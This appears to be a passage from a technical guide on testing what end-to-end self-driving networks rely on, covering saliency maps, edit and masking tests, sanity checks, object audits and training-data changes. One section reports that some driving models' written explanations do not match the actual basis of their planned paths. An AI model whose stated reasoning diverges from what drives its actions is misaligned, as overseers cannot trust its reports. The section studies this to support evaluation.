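NVIDIA's engineers wanted a map they could watch while the car was moving, and they designed one around the structure of PilotNet. PilotNet has a layer that normalises the image, followed by convolutional layers and then three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer. Its designers intended the convolutional layers to find features and the fully connected layers to turn them into steering, although nothing in training enforces this division. The network outputs 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius, so a straight road corresponds to 0.

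The input image is 66 pixels high and 200 wide. The first three convolutional layers use 5 by 5 filters that move two positions at a time, and the last two use 3 by 3 filters that move one position at a time. The feature maps therefore shrink from 31 by 98 to 14 by 47, 5 by 22, 3 by 20 and finally 1 by 18. The deepest maps contain the features most closely tied to the steering, but each is a single row of 18 numbers, so it doesn't show how high in the image a feature is. VisualBackProp combines these maps with the shallow ones, which are detailed but also respond to much that doesn't matter for steering.

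Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, give the procedure:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one.
2. Enlarge the averaged map of the deepest layer to the size of the map below it.
3. Multiply the two maps, position by position. The result is an intermediate mask.
4. Enlarge this mask and multiply it by the next map down, and repeat until the mask reaches the size of the image.
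5. Scale the final mask so that its values run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the top layer has two 2 by 2 feature maps. The first has rows (0, 2) and (4, 0), and the second has rows (0, 0) and (2, 2). Their average has rows (0, 1) and (3, 1). If the layer's filter is 2 by 2 and moves two positions at a time, enlarging the average copies each number into a 2 by 2 block. The table shows this enlarged map multiplied by a 4 by 4 map from the layer below, then divided by the largest value, 6.

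| Row | Top map, enlarged | Map below | Product | Scaled mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.17 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0.33 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 6, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.17, 0 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 6, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0.17 |

The lower map has the value 2 in its top left and bottom left corners. The top left value disappears from the mask because the top map is 0 there, while the bottom left value becomes one of the mask's two brightest points. The two brightest points form a slanting line in the lower left, like the left edge of a road. In PilotNet, the filters overlap as they move, so the enlarged blocks overlap too and the mask is more blurred.

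The calculation is fast because it reuses activations the network has already produced. In *VisualBackProp*, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) measured 2.0 milliseconds per mask on a laptop graphics chip. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that traces the output back through every layer, took 24.6 milliseconds. The two methods produced similar masks on road images. This counts somewhat in favour of VisualBackProp, since the older method, unlike VisualBackProp, starts from the output, but the researchers judged the similarity by eye.

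The five steps don't use the steering angle. They build the mask from activations in the convolutional layers and ignore the fully connected layers. If every weight in the last layer were 0, the network would never steer, but the mask would be unchanged and would still show bright lane lines. Because the method ignores the fully connected layers, *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), a study of a small self-driving vehicle, doubts that the method finds the region behind the output.

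The 2016 paper offers a mathematical defence, but only for the convolutional part. It defines a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer as a sum over all paths from the pixel to that layer:

φ = x × Σ Π w·a/(a + b),

where x is the pixel's value, and w, a and b are the weight, activation and bias at each step of a path. VisualBackProp instead calculates a constant times

x × Σ Π a,

which leaves out the weights. A connection that suppresses the next unit therefore counts the same as one that excites it. The researchers argue that the difference is small when the filters are small, because there are then few paths. That is not a convincing reason, as a few paths can still have very different weights.

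The masks are still useful because training shapes the filters to help with steering, and filters that respond strongly deep in the network were often retained for that reason. But the mask alone cannot show that a highlighted region controls the steering, so NVIDIA also shifted the highlighted pixels and measured the change in steering.

### Attention weights

Many recent driving networks contain attention layers, which calculate how much each part of the image should contribute to the next step. The network divides the image into patches and gives each patch j a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ, which are both lists of numbers. The part of the network that is gathering information has a query, q. The attention weight on patch j is

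aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the lists. The weights add up to 1, and the layer's output is Σ aⱼvⱼ. An engineer can read the weights from inside the network and display them over the image at no extra cost.

A patch with a large attention weight can have little influence on the steering. If a patch of grass has a weight of 0.8 but a value of 0, it adds nothing to the output, and a patch of road with a weight of 0.2 can determine the steering alone. After the first attention layer, each patch also contains information from the others, so the weight on a "grass" patch may partly reflect the road beside it. Most networks have several attention layers, each with several sets of weights, and the engineer has to choose which to show.

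These maps can look alarming even in a network designed for a narrow task. In the parking system described in *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention* (2025), ordinary self-attention was scattered over irrelevant areas instead of the parking space and its surroundings. The attention map alone does not show whether those areas also affected the steering.

| Method | Starts from the steering output? | Cost per image | Finest detail | Type of network |
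|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | One pass forward, one back | Single pixels, often noisy | Almost any |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Dozens of passes | Single pixels | Almost any |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | One pass forward, one back | One cell of a feature map | Convolutional |
| VisualBackProp | No | Less than one pass forward | Nearly single pixels | Convolutional |
| Attention weights | No | None | One image patch | With attention layers |

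VisualBackProp is a very good choice for a live display in the car because it is fast. Speed matters little when diagnosing a network on recorded images, and a method that starts from the steering output is better for that purpose. Grad-CAM suits PilotNet poorly because a map made from the last convolutional layer would have only one row.

### What maps of driving networks have shown

The 2017 saliency maps of PilotNet highlighted lane lines, the bases of cars, and roadside grass and bushes, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. On a street without lane markings, they highlighted the parked cars that marked the edge of the road. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the engineers believed no such vehicle had been in the training data.

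By 2020, PilotNet used a deeper network that planned a path instead of a steering angle, and a monitor in the car showed its saliency map in bright green. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar pattern in this network. On a narrow road without markings, the map was brightest where the grass met the pavement. At a busy junction, it highlighted the painted lines in the direction of travel but not those of the crossing.

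The networks in the VisualBackProp paper were trained on 190,000 images of an American road, and their saliency maps changed sensibly from frame to frame. When the left lane marking disappeared, the bright area moved to the right one. Where shadows fell across the road, only the markings between them lit up. The paper also links poor cues to large errors, but its evidence is one sharp turn where the network's steering wheel angle was off by more than 20 degrees, which is too little to establish a general link.

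Other teams found similar results on other cars. In *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018), Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues trained a network on more than 200 hours of driving around Paris. The network's saliency maps highlighted road markings and road borders. After extra training on a test track, they also highlighted traffic cones.

In *Deep Steering* (2017), the highlighted regions included lane markings, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley, which the researchers counted as informative. The valley may be bright partly because their version of VisualBackProp adds each layer's averaged map to the mask after multiplying. In the worked example, this addition would have kept the top left corner at 2 instead of letting it fall to 0. A strong outline can therefore stay visible even if the deeper layers don't respond to it.

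*Multimodal End-to-End Learning for Autonomous Steering in Adverse Road and Weather Conditions* (Maanpää, Taher and colleagues, 2020) presents saliency maps for a Finnish network that used both a camera and a LiDAR. More than half of the network's training data came from winter roads. The camera maps highlighted lane lines, especially the right one, and other features that followed the curve of the road. They also highlighted some high-contrast features unrelated to the curve. This suggests that PilotNet's map may have highlighted the construction vehicle only because it had strong edges.

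The LiDAR maps in the same study appeared to show the right lane line, the road and its shoulders, and some objects beyond the road. They were hard to read because each LiDAR image had only 11 rows. The researchers also displayed the values on a logarithmic scale to make weak activations visible. On a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1, a point at 1% of the maximum appears half as bright as the maximum, so a weak response to a tree can look important.

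Season can change the map too. In lane-keeping tests described in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026), the bright areas generally moved from the road in summer to the side of the road in winter. One would expect this shift if a network relies on the roadside when snow hides the road surface, but the maps alone cannot show that the roadside affected the steering. Three of the network types also highlighted unimportant regions away from the road.

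Researchers now often use saliency maps to promote a new kind of network. *Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) reports that its own network and one competing network consistently focused on the road's horizon, while the focus of another drifted outside the road. *Neuronal Stochastic Attention Circuit (NSAC) for Probabilistic Representation Learning* (2026) used Grad-CAM in a simple racing game and found that its network focused on the whole curve of the road, while the others often had scattered maps. Its network also stayed closest to the centre of the road. That is encouraging, but a network can drive better for many reasons, and a map focused on the road is weak evidence for any one of them.

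### Turning a map into a number

Pictures are hard to compare across hundreds of images, so it helps to measure how much saliency falls on each part of the scene. The engineer first labels every pixel as road, background or another region, by hand or with a separate network trained for the job. For region R, the ratio to calculate is

ratio = (share of total saliency in R) / (share of all pixels in R).

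If saliency were spread evenly, every region would have a ratio of 1. If the background covers 70% of the pixels and holds 84% of the saliency, its ratio is 0.84/0.70 = 1.2. The road, with the remaining 30% of the pixels and 16% of the saliency, has a ratio of 0.16/0.30 = 0.53. An average background pixel is therefore 2.25 times as salient as an average road pixel.

The engineer should report the share beside the ratio, because a background with a low ratio can still hold much of the saliency. If the same background held 35%, its ratio would be only 0.5. With integrated gradients, the engineer should use absolute values, because positive and negative scores could otherwise cancel out. Comparing images with the usual verge to images without it is also useful, since a high average may come entirely from one kind of road.

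In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) used regional shares to study how American-trained networks adapt to Australia, where people drive on the left. They trained PilotNet and a deeper network, ResNet, on American recordings, either unaltered or mirrored, then trained some copies further on 30,000 Australian highway images. They used integrated gradients to compute saliency maps for randomly chosen test images, and divided each image at the lane lines into left, centre and right regions.

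| Training | PilotNet: squared error | PilotNet: left, centre, right | ResNet: squared error | ResNet: left, centre, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 343.59 | 25.3%, 42.2%, 32.5% | 359.57 | 16.1%, 32.1%, 51.8% |
| Mirrored American | 930.03 | 75.0%, 21.0%, 4.4% | 824.27 | 64.9%, 15.9%, 19.2% |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 41.2%, 48.5%, 10.3% | 4.18 | 44.0%, 27.1%, 28.9% |
| Mirrored American, then Australian | 3.51 | 53.4%, 27.0%, 19.2% | 3.88 | 52.2%, 27.9%, 19.9% |

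Further training on Australian roads moved saliency to the left and greatly reduced the error, and starting from mirrored images helped a little more. PilotNet's squared error of 930 corresponds to a typical error of about 30 degrees, compared with about 2 degrees for the best copy. The researchers take the move to the left as a sign of successful adaptation. But the copies trained only on mirrored images had the largest share of saliency on the left and also the largest errors, so more saliency on the expected side does not imply better steering.

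The shares are also not corrected for the size of the regions. PilotNet's 53.4% on the left would be about 1.1 times the left region's share of the pixels if that region covered half of them, but about 2.1 times if it covered a quarter. A bigger drawback for studying background reliance is that the main analysis excluded the sky, trees and surrounding objects. All four PilotNet copies had some saliency there, which the researchers removed to compare the parts of the road. That suited their question, but a test for background reliance has to count those pixels.

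### Mistakes in reading maps

The engineer should choose which frames to show before looking at any maps, for example by taking every 500th frame and every place where the verge stops. Picking the frames where the map looks most sensible or most alarming can make an ordinary network look excellent or broken. Individual maps are still useful for explaining a particular swerve, as long as nobody treats them as typical.

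Region size distorts both visual impressions of a saliency map and calculations based on it. Grass and trees often fill most of an image, so even an evenly spread map puts most of its brightness on them. If an engineer crops out the sky before calculating the ratios, the background covers a smaller share of the pixels and its ratio can rise or fall, even though the network has not changed.

A bright line where the road meets the grass is the hardest case to interpret. A filter that detects an edge responds to the difference between the two sides, so the line doesn't prove that the network relies on either the road or the grass. The network might follow any border of the road, or it might need a green area beside a grey one. It might also depend on which side is brighter, as ALVINN did on snowy and clear paths. A narrow strip on each side of the border should therefore be a separate region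 in the ratio calculation, so that it doesn't inflate the figure for the road or the background.

A map can also highlight the right place while the network uses something there that people cannot see. In mid-2019, new versions of PilotNet improved in NVIDIA's simulator but drove less steadily on the road. The simulator altered real video to show the view from a slightly different position, which distorted upright objects such as lampposts and left faint traces elsewhere. The training images had the same distortions, and the networks had learned to steer by them. Some of the traces were too subtle for a person to notice, and they appeared even in artificial images of a completely flat world. A map that highlighted a patch of road surface would therefore have looked normal. The engineers got their first clue when networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator,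 following the path of the human driver who had recorded the video.

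## Checking that the highlighted regions control the steering

A saliency map can look sensible even when the network steers by something else. It may highlight a lane line only because the line has a strong edge, while the steering depends on the grass beside it. An engineer can check this by moving, removing or replacing one part of the image and measuring how much the steering changes. This test should come first because it measures the effect on steering directly. The engineer can next mask smaller regions one at a time. Testing the saliency method on a network with random weights then shows whether its maps depend on anything the network has learned. Planners that track objects or produce written explanations need further checks.

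### Moving part of the image

VisualBackProp builds its maps without using the steering output, so in 2017 Bojarski and colleagues tested PilotNet by editing its input images. They divided each image into a salient part, which contained every region where the map exceeded a threshold, widened by 30 pixels, and a second part, which contained the rest. They widened the regions because a unit deep in the network responds to a large area of the image, and they chose the 30 pixels by trial.

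They then shifted the salient part of each image, the rest of it, or the whole image sideways by various distances. For each distance they took the median change in the network's output over 200 images. Moving the salient part changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by almost as much as moving the whole image. Moving the rest had a much smaller effect.

This test is much better evidence for the maps than their appearance, but it does not show that PilotNet steered independently of the scenery. "The rest" of the image was only what the map left unmarked, and the map had marked grass edges, bushes and parked cars. When the researchers moved the salient part, they moved the verge along with the lane lines.

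The weighted sums from the two-cue example show how much this can hide. Suppose the map highlights both the road edge and the grass line, and shifting the whole image calls for a 10-degree correction. The table gives the average change in steering for three networks.

| What moves | Uses only the road edge (weight 0.8) | Uses both (0.29 road, 0.71 grass) | Uses only the grass (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
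| Whole image | 8 degrees | 10 degrees | 10 degrees |
| Salient part (road edge and grass) | 8 degrees | 10 degrees | 10 degrees |
| The rest | 0 degrees | 0 degrees | 0 degrees |
| Road edge alone | 8 degrees | 2.9 degrees | 0 degrees |
| Grass alone | 0 degrees | 7.1 degrees | 10 degrees |

All three networks pass NVIDIA's test perfectly, including the one that would fail when it reached a bridge. Their results differ only in the last two rows. To check for background reliance, an engineer should therefore choose the regions by what they contain, using the same labels as for the saliency ratios, and move the road edge and the verge separately.

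The size of the highlighted regions also affects the result. If the 30 pixels refer to the 66 by 200 image that PilotNet receives, widening a single highlighted point by that much in every direction can cover 61 by 61 pixels, or 28% of the image. A few such points would make most of the image salient, and moving most of the image would have a large effect on the steering. A useful control is to move a randomly chosen region of the same size. If that changes the steering just as much, the map has not identified a region that matters more than others of its size.

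The median can also hide a fault that appears only on some roads. If moving the background had changed the steering sharply in 90 of the 200 images and not at all in the other 110, the median change would have been zero. The engineer should also report the largest changes and look at the images where they occurred.

Moving a region of the image leaves a gap on one side and a seam on the other, and the network may respond to these instead of to the missing grass. Replacing the grass verge with concrete from another recording looks more natural, but it adds concrete as well as removing grass. Engineers can separate these effects by trying several replacements. If the steering changes with concrete, gravel and bare earth, the cause is probably the loss of the grass, but if it changes only with bright concrete, the network may be reacting to the concrete.

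### Masking one region at a time

Moving the whole verge shows whether it matters, but not which part of it does. In 2017, Kim and Canny, in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, described a way to test each highlighted region separately, which they called causal filtering. They used a network with an attention layer, and worked as follows:

1. The network reduces each image of 80 by 160 pixels to a grid of 10 by 20 cells and calculates an attention weight for each cell.
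2. A program enlarges the grid to the size of the image and blurs it slightly.
3. It scatters 500 random points over the map, with more of them where the attention is high, and repeats this for several consecutive video frames.
4. It groups points that lie close together in space and time into clusters, and discards isolated points.
5. It draws an outline around one cluster and sets every pixel inside to zero.
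6. It runs the network on the masked image and compares the result with the original. If masking the cluster has no effect, the program removes it from the map.

The recordings came from three collections made in California, totalling about 16 hours of driving and more than 1.2 million frames. Comma.ai, a company that develops driver-assistance systems, supplied about 7 hours of highway and city driving, by day and night. The online school Udacity supplied about 8 hours of city driving, and a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley supplied about 1 hour of highway driving. Of the highlighted clusters, 62% had no effect on the output in the Comma.ai recordings and 58% had none in the Hyundai recordings.

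Trees and bushes were typical false sources of attention, especially where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny explain this by comparing attention to peripheral vision. The attention layer has to pass on anything that might be a sign, and later layers can ignore it if it turns out to be a bush. This is plausible, and it means that an attention map full of foliage is not necessarily a problem. The paper calls these clusters "spurious", but they are nearly the opposite of a spurious correlation that the network has learned, because the steering does not depend on them even though the map highlights them.

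The remaining clusters are the ones to inspect for background reliance. If masking a bush changes the steering on a road that the bush does not border, the engineer has found a fault in the network rather than just stray highlighting on the map.

Anyone who repeats the procedure should measure the absolute change in steering, |ŷ(masked) − ŷ(original)|, whether or not masking improves accuracy. Kim and Canny describe the effect of masking partly as a loss of prediction accuracy, but masking a harmful cue can make the steering more accurate. If a billboard makes the network steer too far left, hiding it brings the output closer to the human's.

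The colour of the mask can also mislead. ALVINN's network might have treated a black patch in the upper left corner as more grass. Testing with grey, blurred and textured patches checks for this.

Masking one region at a time also fails when two cues can replace each other. Suppose a network steers by the verge when it is visible and otherwise by the road edge. Masking either one alone leaves the steering unchanged, so the procedure would remove both from the map. Masking them together would show that the steering depends on them. Ten clusters form only 45 pairs, so testing every pair on a few hundred frames is practical.

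The procedure starts from the attention map, so it can rule out highlighted regions that do not affect the steering but is unlikely to find a cue that the map did not highlight. Masking each square of a regular grid takes longer but does not depend on the map.

### Testing the saliency method itself

Some saliency methods produce nearly the same map whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and computes a new map after each step. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that hardly changes in either test cannot explain what the network learned from its data.

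On image classifiers, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This method works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained network.

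Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, a bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by signed score changed almost immediately, but the ranking by absolute score stayed similar. The method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the starting image, so the bird's shape shows through even when the gradients are noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that without this multiplication, maps of a network trained on shuffled labels looked random, as they should.

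A second advantage of leaving out the multiplication for a driving network is that dark grass no longer gets a score of zero just because the starting picture is black. But the scores no longer add up to the difference between the two outputs, so they cannot show how many degrees of steering each region accounts for.

The regional ratios need a similar check, since they use absolute values. If the background has a ratio of 1.2 with both trained and random weights, that ratio probably reflects the texture of the grass rather than what the network learned. Computing the ratio for five or ten copies with random weights takes little extra work, because none of them needs training.

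VisualBackProp ignores the fully connected layers, so it must fail the first steps of the weight test. The edit test is therefore a much better reason to trust PilotNet's maps than anything in the method's design.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects in images, so their use is not limited to classifiers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls for the result of at least one of the tests, along with measures of the map's stability and of whether it matches the network's behaviour.

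Passing the weight-randomization test shows only that a saliency map depends on the network's weights. Gradient maps pass this test, yet they can miss grass that determines the steering. A method that fails is unsuitable for diagnosis. If a method passes, its maps still need to be checked with an edit test, which changes parts of the image and measures whether the steering changes.

### When nobody suspects the cue

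Edit tests work best when the engineer already suspects that a particular part of the scene, such as the verge, influences the steering. The evidence on whether saliency maps can identify such parts is discouraging.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They planted a cue in the images of one class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes and checked that more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class that had the cue in training. They used this edit test as the standard for judging the maps.

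When the image contained a tag, the maps usually highlighted it, even for networks that ignored the tag. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On the dog photographs, gradient maps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that did not, so the maps did not distinguish the two groups. On the hand X-rays, networks that relied on the tag scored higher, at 0.65 against 0.56, but the difference was still small.

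Every method struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. This is the most worrying result for driving, because a background cue may have no clear outline. No single bright patch on a map would reveal a cue such as the brightness of a verge or the haze over a field.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with saliency maps. Warning people about possible false cues did not lower the rating with saliency maps. The maps made people somewhat more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifier. Only the group that received a warning and used a method that measures the network's response to a concept named in advance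 rejected it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by testing whether a computer could detect what people missed. For each planted cue, they used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on saliency maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. It identified the kind of network correctly 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the cue, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps therefore contained information about the fault, although often in a form that people could not perceive.

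This result is not yet very useful to someone with only one driving network. The people looking at the maps did not know about the fault, but the classifier had been trained on networks with the same planted cue. Using this method to check for reliance on grass verges would mean training many networks with and without that fault, whereas an edit test would take an afternoon.

Engineers should choose which cues to test from the list of scenery that counts as background on the route. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps on images that contain the suspected cue, for the output that the cue accompanied in training. If a verge on the left accompanied steering to the right, engineers should check what pushes the output to the right in images with that verge.

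### Auditing planners that track objects

Many recent planners store a record, called a query, of each object they detect, and use these queries to plan a path. An engineer can delete one query and see how the path changes, without editing the image. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to audit finished planners without retraining them, unlike CausalVAD, which retrains the planner.

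The audit starts from the premise that training statistics alone cannot distinguish a cause from something that always occurs with it. If human drivers always happened to brake near a certain kind of mailbox, deleting the mailbox would change the network's plan, just as deleting a car ahead would. Comparing sunny, rainy and night scenes would not separate the two either, because the mailbox would be linked to braking in all of them. The audit therefore uses outside information about whether the object could physically get in the car's way.

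For each object i, the audit calculates an influence, Ĩᵢ, which is the change in the planned path when it deletes the object, divided by the largest such change in the scene. It then calculates a physical relevance,

ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ,

where cᵢ is the detector's confidence, πᵢ is how far the object or its predicted motion overlaps the car's path, τᵢ is how soon the two could collide, and ωᵢ gives extra weight to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The final score is

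score = Ĩᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) × (1 + λσᵢ).

Here σᵢ measures how much the influence varies between environments, and λ sets how much this variation affects the score. The audit flags objects with scores above 0.5. If ρᵢ is at least 0.6, it sets the score to 0 so that it never flags an object that could plausibly matter.

The researchers first tried this on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner they had programmed to brake for mailboxes, and for billboards in sunny weather. Mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06, which gives a score of about 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79 if σ is 0. Vehicles in or entering the car's path had an influence of 0.76, but their relevance of 0.78 kept their score low.

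| Rule for flagging an object | Flagged objects that were real faults | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| High influence only | 34% | 92% |
| Low physical relevance only | 19% | 91% |
| Influence that varies between environments | 11% | 20% |
| Full audit score | 95% | 89% |

These results support the argument that influence alone is not enough. However, the test somewhat favored the score, because the researchers built the scenes so that the planted faults involved physically irrelevant objects, which the score is designed to detect.

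The audit tested SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames from real recordings, with 4,016 object queries. Deleting a relevant object changed the plan by 0.046 on average (as a fraction of the original), and deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005, so the planner mostly responded to relevant objects. Deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the planner occasionally relies severely on false cues. But they compare the largest of many values with an average, which may exaggerate the problem. It would be fairer to compare the most influential irrelevant object with the most influential relevant one.

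When the researchers removed the flagged objects, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose from 0.89 to 0.96 m. They conclude that this distance barely reflects what a planner relies on, which fits the earlier evidence on open-loop tests. The small rise could also mean that some flagged objects were useful, and only closed-loop driving could show whether they were.

The paper also warns against using the same rule to choose objects for the repair and for the stability test. When the repair removed every object with low physical relevance and the test then tried to delete those same objects, the score was a perfect 1.00 because nothing was left to delete. That repair had removed 67% of all objects, most of which the planner had never relied on. The only stability test available on real frames had this flaw, so SparseDrive's reported improvement from 0.887 to 0.896 is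 at best an upper limit.

This audit is poorly suited to testing reliance on grass and walls because it can delete only objects that the detector reports, and a verge normally has no object query. The physical rule also needs care with signs. A warning sign beside the road has a relevance close to zero because it will never collide with the car, but it is still a good reason to slow down. The audit is more useful for finding reliance on parked cars, bystanders and other objects near the road. An image edit test should cover the rest of the scenery.

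### Asking the model to explain itself

Some driving models from 2025 and 2026 produce a written explanation along with a planned path. The evidence so far suggests that engineers cannot safely rely on the explanation to tell whether the background affected the plan, because it may not match the plan's real basis.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,285 questions about real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The questions distinguish between things that affect the car now, things that soon could, and visible things that have no effect, such as a car parked out of the way. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four scored below 40%. Random guessing would give 45.8%. The ten models trained for driving were on average 6.8 percentage points less accurate on irrelevant objects than on relevant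 ones, so they tended to treat conspicuous but irrelevant objects as causes. The three general-purpose models tended to make the opposite mistake.

Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions had a correlation of only −0.1 with error in the planned path. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and comparing models cannot show whether a particular explanation matches a particular plan.

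A smaller experiment in the same paper tested this directly by replacing the models' written reasoning with texts that called for contradictory behaviour. The path planned by one model, Alpamayo-1.5, stayed the same every time. The path planned by another, OpenREAD, stayed the same whenever it could use the camera images. The experiment used a single scene, so it shows that a plan can be independent of the explanation but not how often this happens. The test is easy to repeat on any model whose reasoning the engineer can edit.

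Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained five small models on videos of traffic accidents to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. In the footage from just before the collision, they masked either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was masked. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the cause was masked, 45.7% when an irrelevant object was masked and 45.8% when background was masked. Several other models were slightly more sensitive to the real cause, but none came close to the human pattern.

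Training the models to write about what would have happened without the cause did not make them more selective. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the three rates became 52.4%, 54.6% and 51.9%. The training did make it more cautious, choosing to stop or slow down in 69% of cases on videos of normal driving, compared with 25% for the version without such reasoning. A model can therefore give better explanations and make safer-looking decisions without any improvement in what it responds to.

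The equal rates do not prove that these models relied on the background, since the models may have reacted to the masks themselves or made unstable decisions. Running the unedited video twice, like the repeat drive in the roadside test, would show how often the decision changes by chance.

### Reading the map and the edits together

When a map and an edit test disagree, the engineer should normally trust the edit test, provided the edit changes the steering clearly more than a same-sized edit elsewhere does. The table assumes the engineer has edited the background and the task-relevant cues separately.

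| Saliency map highlights | Editing only the background | Editing only the task-relevant cues | Most likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road edge and markings | Little change | Large change | The network steers by the road in these scenes | Repeat with other scenery and light |
| Road edge and markings | Large change | Little change | Background reliance that the map missed | Treat as a fault; test the saliency method with random weights |
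| Background | Large change | Little change | Strong background reliance | Find the responsible part by masking smaller regions |
| Background | Little change | Large change | False alarm in the map, or a backup cue | Edit both together to check for a backup |
| Border between road and verge | Large change | Large change | The network uses both, or the contrast between them | Change colour and brightness separately from position |
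| Anything | Little change | Little change | Two cues that replace each other, copied past motion, or edits that are too weak | Edit both together; then vary the speed and other inputs |
| Anything | Large change | Large change, and the same for random patches | Reaction to the edit itself, or unstable output | Use more natural replacements and repeat the unedited run |

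## Changing the training data so that the background stops predicting steering

If tests show that a network relies on roadside scenery to steer, the most direct remedy is to change the training data so that the scenery no longer predicts the steering angle but the road still does. If the grass line often appears in positions unrelated to the steering angle, a network that uses it has a higher loss, and training shifts the weights towards relying on the road edge.

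### How much replacing the grass helps

In the two-cue example, the network sees the road edge with some noise, r = y + n, and the grass line cleanly, g = y. Suppose that an engineer replaces the grass line with an unrelated value, z, in a share q of the training images. This value has the same average and variance as the original but does not depend on the steering. The error on an edited image is

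y − a(y + n) − b·z = (1 − a)·y − a·n − b·z,

and its average square is

(1 − a)² + 0.25a² + b².

The last term, b², is a direct penalty for using the grass. Over the whole mixture of edited and unedited images, least squares gives

a = (1 − (1 − q)²) / (1.25 − (1 − q)²) and b = (1 − q)(1 − a).

The table shows the average output when the car needs a correction of 10 degrees, with the average squared error in brackets.

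| Images with replaced grass | Weight on road edge | Weight on grass | Where the grass is missing | On ordinary roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 degrees (1.00) | 10 degrees (0) |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.51 | 4.3 degrees (0.37) | 9.4 degrees (0.05) |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.125 | 7.5 degrees (0.20) | 8.75 degrees (0.16) |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0 | 8 degrees (0.20) | 8 degrees (0.20) |

The last column shows that the network steers less accurately on roads that still have their grass, because it now relies on a noisier cue. Replacing the grass in half of the images brings nearly all of the benefit and loses somewhat less accuracy than replacing it in all of them. Part of this loss may disappear when the network drives, because a car that has turned too little is still off course in the next image and the network turns again.

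Replacing the grass also works better than adding the same number of bridges. The weight on the road edge was 0.29 when 10% of the training images had no grass, but it is 0.43 with replaced grass. This is because a network that relies on grass is pushed to steer the wrong way when the grass is in the wrong place, whereas it only loses a cue when the grass is missing.

Engineers routinely alter training images, which is called data augmentation, but they introduced most of these alterations for other purposes. The background still predicts steering after many of these changes.

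| Change to the image | Does the road still predict steering? | Does the scenery still predict steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the image and reverse the steering | Yes | Yes |
| Shift the whole image and correct the steering | Yes | Yes |
| Change the brightness or colour of the whole image | Yes | Yes by its position, less by its colour |
| Add random noise to every pixel | Less, because thin lines disappear | Yes, if it fills a large area |
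| Change the weather or season | Yes, if the road stays in place | Yes by its position, less by its colour |
| Replace the roadside with one from a randomly chosen image | Yes | No |

### Pomerleau's structured noise

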